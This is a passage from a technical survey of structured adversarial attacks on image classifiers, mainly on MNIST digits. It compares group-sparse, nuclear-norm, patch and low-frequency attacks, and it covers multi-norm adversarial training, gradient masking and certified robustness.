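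Every StrAttack example in this experiment also lies in the L-infinity ball, so the best unstructured attack must do at least as well. StrAttack's small lead at 0.4 therefore reflects a better search. The result shows that an attacker can leave almost two-thirds of the image unchanged without measurably weakening the attack. Robustness again drops sharply just past the training radius.

### Counting blocks directly

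The group norm removes some blocks and shrinks the ones it keeps. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) replaces the sum of block sizes with the number of changed blocks and keeps an L-infinity limit. Each changed block then adds the same penalty however large its change is, so the penalty does not shrink it. The block step still splits into one small problem per block. However, counting blocks makes the penalty non-convex, and the method is guaranteed to converge only to a critical point, which may not be the best solution.

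Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta also combined group sparsity with explainability in their GSE attack. More recent work includes *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

### One row-times-column pattern at a time

A limit on the nuclear norm favours changes in which whole rows and columns vary together. Kazemi and colleagues search the nuclear-norm ball of radius r with the Frank-Wolfe method, which Wu and colleagues also used for moving ink. The attack starts with no change and repeats three steps:

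1. It writes the gradient of the loss as a 28-by-28 matrix and finds the leading pair of singular vectors, u and v.
2. It forms the pattern r·uvᵀ, the most harmful change of that radius for a linear score.
3. It replaces the current change δ with (1 − s)δ + s·r·uvᵀ, where s is a step size between 0 and 1.

Each pattern changes the pixel in row i and column j by r·uᵢvⱼ, so all rows change with the same profile v, which is stronger in some rows and weaker or reversed in others. The total change is a weighted average of such patterns, so it stays inside the ball. It does not have to have low rank, because 20 steps can add 20 different patterns and a 28-by-28 matrix has a rank of at most 28.

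Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021), in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, give the small amount of computation required as a reason for this approach. PGD in the same ball needs all the singular vectors in every round, while Frank-Wolfe needs only the leading pair. This difference matters more for large photographs than for a 28-by-28 digit.

On a blank background, a solid 3 by 3 pixel block of full ink, a horizontal line of full ink 9 pixels long, and a haze that brightens all 784 pixels by 0.107 each have a nuclear norm of 3, so a nuclear norm ball of radius 3 contains all three patterns.

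In practice, the attack altered nearly every pixel in MNIST images, because the leading singular vectors generally involve many rows and columns. Pixels changed by 1 to 5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Kazemi and colleagues consider such widespread changes a poor fit for digits, because they are easy to see against a plain background.

### Mixed results on MNIST

Kazemi and colleagues tested two convolutional networks: LeNet, which has two convolutional layers, and the larger SmallCNN, which has four. Both attacks took 20 steps. The table shows accuracy before and after the attacks.

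| Network | Unaltered | Nuclear norm, radius 1 | Nuclear norm, radius 3 | PGD, L-infinity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, ordinary training | 99.32% | 93.82% | 36.24% | 0.25% |
| SmallCNN, ordinary training | 99.47% | 94.21% | 76.90% | 20.02% |
| LeNet, PGD training | 98.38% | 95.26% | 92.76% | 95.79% |
| SmallCNN, PGD training | 99.12% | 98.19% | 96.66% | 95.77% |

PGD did far more damage to the ordinary networks than the nuclear attack did. After PGD training, the nuclear attack at radius 3 did more damage to LeNet, while PGD did more to SmallCNN.

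We cannot rank the attacks from these figures, because their budgets differ greatly. On the PGD-trained LeNet, the average L2 size of the change was 0.93 for the nuclear attack at radius 3 and 3.87 for PGD. Neither attack's set of allowed changes contains the other's. The L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 includes changes with a nuclear norm of up to about 44, while the nuclear ball of radius 3 includes solid blocks of full ink, which change some pixels by 1.

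The searches were also weak for both attacks. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.2 and could not reach the 0.3 limit unless it began at a random point. *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2022) lists an adversarially trained LeNet with the same 98.38% accuracy on unaltered digits, apparently the same network. Auto-attack, a set of four attacks that need little tuning, reduced its accuracy to 93.67% at a radius of only 0.2. Its true accuracy at 0.3 can be no higher, so most of the nuclear attack's apparent three-point lead over PGD disappears.

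The nuclear attack could also be made stronger. A random start lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained LeNet at radius 3 from 92.76% to 85.37%. At radius 5, its accuracy was 90.39% after 20 Frank-Wolfe steps and 86.61% after 100, but only 69.50% under PGD in the same nuclear ball. On the ordinary LeNet, PGD in the nuclear ball failed, leaving accuracy at 98.01% at a radius the paper does not state. Neither search is reliably stronger, and all of these accuracies are upper bounds that could be well above the true robust accuracy.

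Kazemi and colleagues also attacked ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image as an approximately low-rank matrix. ME-Net relies on digits having a low-rank structure that adversarial changes lack, so a low-rank attack is a natural test. On LeNet with this defence, accuracy was 75.41% under the nuclear attack at radius 3 and 74.88% under PGD. A single large gradient step within the same perturbation limit as PGD lowered accuracy to 46.18%. Kazemi and colleagues attribute PGD's weak result to gradient masking, in which the defence makes gradients a poor guide for attacks. With a random start, the nuclear attack lowered accuracy to 52.63%. The digit results therefore do not clearly show that low-rank changes are especially effective against this defence.

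### Larger drops on CIFAR-10

The nuclear attack looks much more powerful on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 network fell from 81.25% to 44.28% at nuclear radius 1 and to 3.06% at radius 3. PGD at the usual L-infinity radius for these images, 8/255, reduced it to 49.95%.

Much of the contrast with MNIST comes from the budgets. At radius 3, the nuclear attack's average L2 size on CIFAR-10 was 3.37, twice PGD's 1.68, while on MNIST it was about a quarter of PGD's. The changes allowed in training also differed in size. Those in the CIFAR-10 training ball have an L2 size of at most 1.74, so the nuclear attack at radius 3 usually went well beyond anything the network had trained on. The MNIST training ball reaches an L2 size of 8.4, nine times the average size of the nuclear changes on MNIST.

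The comparison at radius 1 is fairer because the nuclear changes were slightly smaller than PGD's, with an average L2 size of 1.38. They still left accuracy about 6 points lower than PGD's changes did. This is modest evidence that the PGD-trained photograph network had a real weakness to low-rank changes.

Kazemi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers protected by randomised smoothing and concluded that the attack could reduce accuracy to the certified level. For one classifier, accuracy under the nuclear attack at radius 0.25 was 48.66%, lower than the certified accuracy of 52.26% at an L2 radius of 0.25. A change's L2 size never exceeds its nuclear norm, so the certificate covers every change the attack could make, and the two figures cannot both be right for the same classifier and images. It is more likely that the two tests used different images, numbers of noisy copies or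 versions of the classifier than that the certificate's proof is wrong.

### Patches, rectangles and drawn lines

StrAttack and the nuclear attack add a pattern to the existing pixel values. An attacker can also replace pixel values entirely. The table shows how many choices such an attacker has on a 28-by-28 digit.

| Overwritten shape | Discrete choices | Free brightness values |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 5 by 5 pixels | 576 positions | 25 |
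| One whole row or column | 56 | 28 |
| Blank square of 5 by 5 pixels | 576 positions | none |
| Blank rectangle of any size | 164,836 | none |
| Full-ink line between any two pixels, one pixel wide | 306,936 | none |

If the attacker cannot choose brightness values, a program can try every possible change. Testing all positions of a blank 5 by 5 square on the 10,000 MNIST test digits takes 5.76 million runs of the network, fewer than the rotation grid of Engstrom and colleagues needed. Unlike that grid, the search is also exact, because the square moves in whole pixels and there are no positions between those tested. Trying every rectangle or line would take between 1.6 and 3.1 billion runs, so an attacker would normally restrict the sizes or sample at random.

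Exhaustive search is not feasible when each pixel in the patch can take any brightness. Even if every pixel must be black or white, a 5 by 5 patch has about 34 million possible contents at each position. A natural approach is to run PGD on the 25 values at each position, limited only to the valid range, or to use gradients first to pick promising positions.

Work on structured attacks reports few measured effects on digits. Xu and colleagues cite two attacks that add noise patches, by Brown and colleagues (2017) and Karmon and colleagues (2018), but exclude them because people can see the patches. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Kazemi and colleagues overwrite patches, rectangles or lines on MNIST. Their results for added blocks cannot replace such a test, because those attacks may spread their changes over several separate blocks.

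Drawing a line on a digit can also turn it into a different digit. A stroke across the open top of a 4 can make it a 9, and a short bar at the top of a 1 can make it a 7. The correct answer has then changed, so counting the attack as a success would understate the classifier's robustness. Blank rectangles can cause the same problem by removing the crossing in the middle of an 8. A useful test has to limit the length and position of the shape, or ask people to read the altered images.

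### Smooth patterns

Low-frequency attacks allow only gradual changes in brightness across the image. Any change to a 28-by-28 image is a sum of 784 wave patterns, each the product of a cosine wave down the columns and another along the rows. An attacker who keeps only the 7 lowest frequencies in each direction has 49 patterns left and chooses a strength for each. The narrowest light or dark band in these patterns is between 4 and 5 pixels wide, so the attacker can shade one side of a digit but cannot draw or erase a thin stroke cleanly.

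Such a change is also low-rank, with rank at most 7, because it combines 7 column waves and 7 row waves. But a low-rank change need not be low-frequency, as the chequerboard showed, so a nuclear-norm test doesn't replace a low-frequency one.

For a linear score under an L2 limit, the largest drop a low-frequency change can cause is the radius times the L2 norm of the low-frequency part of the weights. If the weights are spread evenly over all 784 waves, that part has √(49/784), or one quarter, of the full norm, so the attacker needs a change four times as large to do the same damage as an unrestricted attack. If the weights are smooth, the restriction barely weakens the attack. For a network, the effect therefore depends on how smooth its gradients are.

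Kazemi and colleagues cite the low-frequency attack of Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) as a way to shrink the search, but did not test it on digits. They describe their own changes as blur-like and say that these vary continuously, whereas PGD's jump from pixel to pixel. They base this description on looking at photographs, and the nuclear norm does not require changes to vary smoothly.

### How the budget changes the ranking

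A fair comparison of attacks needs a common limit. The main options are the number of changed pixels, the L2 size of the change and how visible it is to people. An experiment by Kazemi and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. They attacked 1,000 MNIST digits on a LeNet trained against L2 attacks. Their attacks included a group version of the nuclear attack, which adds each row-times-column pattern inside a single block, and coordinate search, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. The sizes below are averages over successful attacks.

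| Attack | Accuracy left | Pixels changed | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-nuclear, radius 5 | 44.0% | 90 | 3.08 | 0.97 |
| Auto-attack, L-infinity 0.2 | 43.7% | 556 | 3.98 | 0.20 |
| Coordinate search | 90.7% | 32 | 1.79 | 0.48 |
| Auto-attack, L2 1.0 | 94.4% | 327 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The top two attacks, group-nuclear and Auto-attack, did the same damage. The typical group-nuclear change would meet a limit of 100 changed pixels but not a limit of 0.2 per pixel, while the typical Auto-attack change would meet only the per-pixel limit. The group-nuclear changes were about a quarter smaller in L2 size.

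The choice between coordinate search and the L2 version of Auto-attack also depends on whether the attacker must limit the number of pixels changed, which favors coordinate search, or the L2 size of the change, which favors Auto-attack. In the table, coordinate search lowered accuracy more with a tenth as many pixels, but its changes were nearly twice as large in L2. When Kazemi and colleagues allowed Auto-attack an L2 size of 1.5, which is still below coordinate search's average, accuracy was 87.14% on the same kind of network.

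Comparing average sizes over successful attacks can be misleading, because a stronger attack's average includes digits that are harder to attack. At radius 1, the group-nuclear attack lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 97.0%, so its average covers only about 25 digits, the easiest to attack.

A stated radius may not hold exactly either. At radius 1, the plain nuclear attack's changes had an average nuclear norm of 1.26, probably because the program clamps pixels to the valid range only at the end. Clamping reduces a change's L2 size but can raise its nuclear norm. For example, a 2 by 2 block of changes of 0.5 has a nuclear norm of 1, and setting one of the four changes to zero raises the norm to 1.12. Clamping caused a similar problem in the first Wasserstein attack.

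The same experiment included StrAttack, which left 98% accuracy and changed 462 pixels with a total L2 size of only 0.28. These figures are far from the 119 pixels and L2 size of 2.16 that Xu and colleagues reported, even allowing for a more robust network. In the matching CIFAR-10 test, StrAttack's average L-infinity size was about 2, but no valid change can exceed 1 when pixel values range from 0 to 1. The settings or the pixel scale were probably wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence about StrAttack.

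The accuracy a classifier loses when a given number of pixels change depends on where those pixels are, and the most harmful location varies with both the network and the number of pixels. Cheng and Hu (2020) showed this in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise* by inverting randomly chosen pixels in different parts of MNIST images. With 40 pixels inverted, a convolutional network called VGG-19 was 97.36% accurate when they were on ink and 92.98% when they were on stroke edges, the most harmful location for it. For a simple network without convolutions, edges were the least harmful location, with 91.88% accuracy compared with 87.41% for ink. With 200 pixels inverted, VGG-19 was 73.19% accurate when they were on edges but 36.33% when they were anywhere in the image.

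Comparing attacks at equal visibility is closest to what most people mean by a fair comparison, but visibility is the hardest to measure. Kazemi and colleagues use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the nuclear attack at radius 3 reduced accuracy to 1.68%, with an average SSIM of 0.89. Auto-attack at an L-infinity radius of 16/255 reduced it to 16.29%, with an SSIM of 0.88, so the nuclear attack was clearly stronger at about the same visibility by this measure.

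The nuclear attack's changes had an average L2 size of 3.54, compared with 2.32 for Auto-attack, but this may not mean that the nuclear attack had a larger budget. Auto-attack's average is about what one would expect if the program returned unaltered copies of the images on which it failed and counted them as changes of size zero. The images it did alter would then have an average L2 size of about 3.4, nearly the same as for the nuclear attack, and a lower SSIM than the table suggests. The nuclear attack would then do better on both measures. This result is for photographs, though, and a faint pattern that disappears into a photograph's texture may stand out on the blank background of a digit.

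## Training against one kind of change and testing on another

Researchers usually train a digit classifier to resist a single set of perturbations, most often the L-infinity ball of radius 0.3. On MNIST, the resulting protection often transfers poorly to attacks under other limits, even when both limits use per-pixel norms.

### The L-infinity network under other norms

Schott and colleagues took the trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released and attacked it under three norms. They ran many attacks on each image and kept the smallest change that caused a misclassification. The table gives the median size of that change, followed by accuracy when the size of the change is capped at a fixed limit. ABS and Binary ABS are Schott and colleagues' own classifiers.

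| Network | L-infinity (limit 0.3) | L2 (limit 1.5) | Pixels changed (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.08, 0% | 1.1, 8% | 9, 19% |
| Ordinary training on rounded pixels | 0.34, 64% | 0.9, 3% | 11, 38% |
| L-infinity training | 0.34, 88% | 1.4, 35% | 4, 0% |
| ABS | 0.23, 8% | 2.3, 80% | 22, 78% |
| Binary ABS | 0.44, 77% | 1.3, 39% | 36, 82% |

L-infinity training made the network four times as hard to fool in the L-infinity norm but only slightly harder to fool in L2. It made the network easier to fool when the limit was on the number of pixels changed. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half the digits, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

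The L2 result depends heavily on one attack. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, using the network's predictions but not its gradients. It found changes with a median size of 1.4, while an L2 version of PGD found a median of 4.8. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median above 5, so their network had looked far more robust in L2 than it was.

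### What rounding removes

When pixels are rounded to 0 or 1 at a cut-off of 0.5, a change of up to 0.3 can flip only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8. In MNIST these are mostly grey pixels at the edges of strokes, and changes to them probably cause most of the rounding network's errors at 0.3.

The claim that L-infinity training did little better than rounding holds for the medians, which are both 0.34. At the standard limit of 0.3, however, the trained network was 24 percentage points more accurate.

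Rounding pixel values helps attackers who can make large changes to a few pixels, just as it can help those who move ink. With rounding, flipping k pixels between blank and full ink takes a change with an L2 size of about 0.5√k instead of √k, because rounding turns a change of just over half into a full one.

The effect of rounding also depends on the size of the shift. If every pixel in a digit is 0 or 1, rounding completely undoes a horizontal shift of less than half a pixel, because interpolation leaves each pixel closer to its old value than to its neighbour's. But rounding turns a shift of 0.6 pixels into a shift of one whole pixel.

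### Classifying a digit by redrawing it

Schott and colleagues' alternative, analysis by synthesis (ABS), uses ten generative models, one for each digit. Each model is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to draw images from short codes. To classify an image, the program looks for the code with which each model reproduces it best. It tries 8,000 random codes, then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Apart from a constant, the score for digit c is

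−‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − K(z),

where x is the image, G_c(z) is the drawing from code z, σ sets how much a mismatch counts, and K(z) is a penalty on unusual codes. The digit with the highest score wins. Binary ABS rounds the image before this search.

The formula limits how quickly the scores can change. Suppose the best drawing of the true digit is at an L2 distance of 3 from the image, the best drawing of any other digit is at a distance of 5, and the code penalties are equal. A change of size 1 can at most bring both distances to 4, so no smaller change can alter the answer. Schott and colleagues used this kind of bound to calculate an average safe radius of 0.69 for ABS. This radius is an estimate, not a strict certificate, because it assumes the search found the closest possible drawing of every wrong digit.

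ABS did best in L2, which fits its use of squared distance. It did badly in L-infinity because small changes to all 784 pixels add up to a large squared distance. Rounding fixed this in Binary ABS but halved the accuracy in L2. Both versions resisted changes to a few pixels much better than the other networks did.

ABS searches for a new code for every image, which makes gradients through the classifier hard to compute. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give ABS an unfair advantage. They designed an attack for ABS that gradually blends the image with the best drawing of a wrong digit. At the L2 limit, this attack left ABS at 85% accuracy, while the general-purpose Boundary Attack left it at 83%. ABS may therefore have structural weaknesses that no attack has exploited yet.

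Later comparisons have not settled this. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) copies the published ABS accuracies instead of running new attacks, and describes them as upper bounds. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), points out that ABS is hard to scale because it needs a model for every class and a search for every image. ABS classified only 54% of unaltered photographs correctly in Schott and colleagues' preliminary test on CIFAR-10.

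### Features that resist one attack and fail under another

The ABS results raise the question of whether a classifier can resist several kinds of change at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that no classifier can do so on one simple artificial task.

Each example in the task has d + 1 features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, independent normal variables with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant.

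Suppose d = 400 and α = 2, so that η = 0.1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 400 has mean 40y and standard deviation 20, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An L-infinity attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can move each weak feature's mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, which reverses the sign of the sum's mean, but cannot change the sign of x₀. An L1 attacker whose changes can total 2 can reverse x₀ by changing only that feature, but would need a total of 80 to reverse the means of all the weak features.

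A classifier can resist the L-infinity attack by relying on x₀, or the L1 attack by relying on the sum. Tramèr and Boneh proved that when the L-infinity limit is 2η and the L1 limit is 2, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

The proof constructs inputs that could have come from either label. If y = +1 and the L-infinity attacker reverses the weak features, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. If y = −1 and the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature, the result has exactly the same distribution. The more often a classifier predicts +1 on these inputs, the higher its accuracy under the L-infinity attack, and its accuracy under the L1 attack falls by the same amount. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the two accuracies add up to at most 1.

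### The theorem for pixel changes and movement

For rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid and let the attacker swap x₀ with the feature at one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. The strong feature is now a normal variable with mean y and variance 1/α². The theorem states that for every classifier

average error ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N),

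where the average is over this attack and L-infinity changes of up to 2η, and the last term shrinks as N grows.

A classifier can resist the swaps by ignoring all the positions that x₀ can reach, but then it depends on weak features that the L-infinity attacker can reverse. Proving that no cleverer classifier escapes takes two steps:

1. The attacker swaps x₀ with a randomly chosen position. One unusual value among N noisy ones is hard to detect, so the result is almost indistinguishable from an example with no strong feature. This is true whether x₀ pointed to +1 or −1.
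2. The attacker then reverses the process as if x₀ had pointed the other way, by choosing a value that looks like an opposite strong feature and moving it into place.

The weak features barely change, but the strong one appears to have reversed. The argument from the L1 case then holds up to an error of order 1/√N. For α = 2, N = 49 and d of at least 200, one classifier has an error below 10% under the L-infinity attack and another does under the swaps. But Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

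Real digits differ from this task, which has one informative feature that the attacker can hide among interchangeable ones. A stroke in a real digit has many pixels that keep their arrangement as they move, so a network can learn to recognise it in several positions. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such simple distributions do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

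### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh then tested for the conflict on MNIST, using the network design of Mądry and colleagues. "Max" training creates one altered image for each kind of attack and trains on the one with the highest loss, while "Avg" training trains on all of them. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test digits, with changes limited to 0.3 in L-infinity, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. The last column counts a digit as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

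| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

A network that matched each specialist and whose failures overlapped completely would score 71.8% in the last column. Max training scored 19 points lower, and its lead over avg training is 25 digits, too few to show that it is better.

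Rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels were easier to combine with L-infinity changes.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | Rotation and shift | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rotation and shift | 99.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Avg | 99.2% | 88.2% | 86.4% | 82.9% |
| Max | 98.9% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |

The best possible score in the last column would be 91.4%, so max training fell 7.6 points short. This gap is not negligible, but it is far smaller than in the artificial task. The two kinds of attack also tended to succeed on the same digits. If their successes had been unrelated, only about 77% of digits would have been classified correctly under both. Some digits seem easy to classify robustly whatever the change.

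### Gradient masking in the MNIST results

Part of the poor result for the three norms comes from gradient masking, which makes gradients unreliable for finding attacks. The L-infinity-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under an L2 version of PGD but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. In L1, its accuracy was 58.4% under the stronger of two gradient attacks and 15.0% under an attack that uses only the network's answers.

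Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer. Nearly all its filters had very small weights, and three filters with one large weight each worked as thresholds of the form

ReLU(a(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(a(x − 0.7)),

where x is a pixel's value and a is a positive constant. The network had learned its own version of rounding. A blank pixel raised by up to 0.3 does not activate these filters, so they block most L-infinity changes. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a pixel past 0.3 and activate them, but at x = 0 their gradient is zero, so PGD gets no indication of which pixels to raise. These thresholds may also help explain why robustness can drop so sharply just past the training radius.

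Training against gradient attacks can reward this masking. The L-infinity-trained network was far less robust than the network trained against gradient-based L2 attacks, yet it had a lower loss under those attacks. The L2-trained network had not learned this masking, and PGD was the stronger attack on it, with accuracy at 74.7% under PGD and 81.7% under the Boundary Attack. But the networks trained on all three norms again used thresholds. With max training, accuracy in L2 was 75.7% under PGD and 59.7% under the Boundary Attack.

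The 52.4% score therefore measures what training with gradient attacks achieved, not an unavoidable conflict between the norms. A training method that avoids masking might do better. The L-infinity result of 91.1% shows no sign of the same problem, since accuracy was 98.5% under an attack that doesn't use gradients.

### Moving a digit and then changing its pixels

An attacker can also combine the two kinds of change on one image. For a linear score and two norm balls, the attacker gains nothing by dividing the budget between them, because the drop in the score is a weighted average of the two separate drops. Rotation and shift don't scale this way, since half the allowed positions may do almost as much damage as all of them. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker divide the budget, for example by using half the allowed rotation and shift and half the L-infinity radius. This lowered the max-trained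 network's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Rowe and colleagues let the attacker rotate and shift the digit by up to the full limit, then change the pixels by up to the full L-infinity radius, without dividing a budget between the two. For nearly the same artificial task, they proved that no linear classifier does better than 50% against this attacker if x₀ can reach an eighth of all positions. On unaltered examples from that task, a linear classifier can exceed 99%.

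The table gives their MNIST results. For these results, the loss penalizes differences between the outputs for original and altered digits, with weight β = 6. The pixel attack is Adaptive AutoAttack, a stronger alternative to PGD.

| Training | Pixel attack | Rotation and shift | Worse of the two | One after the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 92.73% | 0.58% | 0.48% | 0.01% |
| Rotation and shift | 0.00% | 97.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
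| Worse of the two | 92.49% | 94.99% | 91.25% | 44.52% |
| One after the other | 90.62% | 92.21% | 88.25% | 58.21% |
| Random choice of all three attacks | 92.19% | 93.60% | 90.33% | 61.74% |

Training on the worse of the two attacks came within 1.5 points of the upper limit implied by the specialists' results. The training method therefore probably caused most of the 7.6-point gap in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, although Rowe and colleagues' coarser grid of rotations and shifts may have missed some failures.

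The network trained on the worse of the two attacks resisted each one separately, but lost more than half its accuracy when the attacker applied both in sequence. Training on random choices among all the attacks gave the highest accuracy against the sequence, but only at β = 6. At β = 1 and β = 3, networks trained only on the sequence were more accurate against it.

Even 61.74% may overstate the network's robustness, because the attack picks the rotation and shift that do the most damage alone and only then searches for pixel changes. It can therefore miss a milder movement that leaves the digit more vulnerable to those changes. The score also depends on which pixel attack is used. The same network scored 75.38% with PGD in place of Adaptive AutoAttack.

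### Penalising the directions of correlated noise

Max and avg training take more computation with every kind of attack added. Roth and colleagues tried to cover a wider range of changes by learning how the pixels in adversarial noise vary together. Their method, structured gradient regularisation, repeats four steps during training:

1. It attacks a batch of images and records the changes.
2. It estimates the covariance of the changes between pixels, giving the new batch a weight of 10% and the earlier estimate 90%.
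3. It rescales this matrix, Σ, so that its average variance matches that of the training images.
4. It trains on the unaltered images with the added penalty (λ/2) gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer and λ sets the penalty's strength.

If the pixels are assumed to be independent and equally variable in the covariance matrix Σ, the penalty becomes an ordinary penalty on the size of the gradient. For MNIST, the full 784 by 784 matrix can be stored. For larger images, Roth and colleagues assume that covariance depends only on the distance between pixels.

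To test long-range correlation, they added random noise in which pixels r apart had correlation exp(−r/ζ). They drew 100 noise patterns for each image and kept the worst. With ζ around 16, the structured penalty gave over 25% higher accuracy than the ordinary gradient penalty. As ζ shrank, the advantage disappeared, as the formula predicts. In the test that used the photographs' own correlations, the structured penalty reached 65.8%, while training directly on correlated noise reached only 57.9%.

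All these long-range results are for CIFAR-10 photographs. On MNIST, Roth and colleagues report only standard attacks, at an L-infinity radius of about 0.125. Under PGD, accuracy was 44.8% for the ordinary network, near 90% with either penalty, and 98.3% with adversarial training. The method may help with shadows or broad stripes on digits, but these experiments do not test that. The correlated noise was random, so an attacker who searched for the worst correlated pattern could do more damage than the worst of 100 draws.

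### Certified training for several norms and unseen changes

Attacks can miss failures and so overstate how well robustness transfers from one kind of change to another. Certified accuracy cannot overstate it, because it counts only images on which robustness has been proven. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) compares certified accuracy on MNIST under several norms. Its method, CURE, trains on interval-based losses for L-infinity and L2 changes. It also encourages the certified margins for the two norms to have similar distributions, so that improving robustness in one norm reduces it less in the other. CURE can train a network from scratch or briefly retrain one already trained for L-infinity robustness.

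| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity 0.3 | L2 1.0 | L1 2.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 98.7% | 92.1% | 69.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| L2 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| CURE, retrained | 98.5% | 90.1% | 83.5% | 64.0% | 63.2% |
| CURE, from scratch | 98.0% | 89.4% | 85.9% | 71.5% | 70.5% |

Training from scratch lowered certified L-infinity accuracy by 2.7 points but raised certified accuracy for all three norms together by 32 points, even though it never used L1 changes. The L-infinity network also has more certified L2 robustness than the earlier attacks might suggest, but the L2 radius here is only 1.0, compared with 1.5 and 2 in those experiments.

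CURE improved robustness to patches more than robustness to geometric changes. Against patches of 2 by 2 pixels, the L-infinity network had a certified accuracy of 68.9%, and CURE's best result was 8.5 points higher. Two simpler ways of combining the norms did worse than L-infinity training alone, at 68.5% and 65.8%. For geometric changes on MNIST, CURE's best improvement was 0.6 points. Jiang and colleagues found that a network trained for geometric robustness lacked robustness to several norms, so robustness does not transfer equally well in both directions.

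A classifier can also reject inputs when its confidence is low. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) trains a network to be less confident on attacked images and rejects inputs below a confidence threshold, set to keep 99% of correctly classified unaltered digits. Against attacks that changed up to 15 pixels, a type not used in training, the network's error rate was 83.5% without rejection and 14.5% with it. An ordinary adversarially trained network's error rate fell from 94.3% to 13.3%, so most of the benefit came from rejection rather than the special training.

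Rejection worked even better against adversarial frames, in which the attacker overwrites the border of the image. The error rate of the confidence-calibrated network fell from 95.4% to 0.2%. MNIST borders are normally blank, so a frame is probably unusually easy to detect. A bent stroke or a small patch near the digit would be a harder test.

It is still difficult to make photograph classifiers robust to several kinds of change at once. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.23% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 photographs for a method that combines several specialised networks, where an image counts as correct only if it is classified correctly under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. *TaFD* (2026) describes a particularly severe conflict when training combines changes limited per pixel with colour shifts or geometric changes.

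### Transfers that recur across experiments

The most consistent result is that L-infinity training fails against rotations and shifts. Accuracy was at most 1.2% in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, Tramèr and Boneh, and Rowe and colleagues. In the last two, training on rotations and shifts also gave almost no protection against L-infinity changes. It is less certain whether L-infinity training makes a network worse against rotations and shifts than an ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues saw a large drop in accuracy, but in the other two experiments the ordinary network's accuracy was already near zero, so it could not fall much further.

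Networks trained against L-infinity changes are also repeatedly weak against L2 changes, provided that the tests include attacks that do not need gradients. Under the Boundary Attack, accuracy fell to 37% in Schott and colleagues' experiment, 14.0% in Tramèr and Boneh's, and 18.2% in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. The experiments set different limits on the size of the change. At least the first two used the same network design, so the threshold filters may be less common in other designs.

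Training against L1 changes protects better against L2 changes, and vice versa. L1-trained networks kept 50.6% accuracy against Tramèr and Boneh's L2 attacks and 62.1% under the Boundary Attack in the other paper. This is plausible because both norms allow large changes to a few pixels, which thresholds at 0.3 do not stop.

The evidence for other transfers is narrower. The evidence that L-infinity certification helps against moved ink on MNIST comes only from tests with the weak projected Sinkhorn attack, and the results of comparing nuclear-norm attacks with PGD depended on the network and the search. Structured gradient regularisation helped against long-range noise in one paper's tests on photographs, and the gain on unseen patches was found with one certified training method and one patch size.

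## Proofs for digits with altered blocks or lines

A proof for the standard L-infinity ball does not cover an attacker who overwrites a block of pixels, so patches need separate proofs. Such proofs are practical because the altered pixels lie next to each other. A program can check the 576 positions of a 5 by 5 patch one at a time, but there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 25 scattered pixels, which is too many to check this way.

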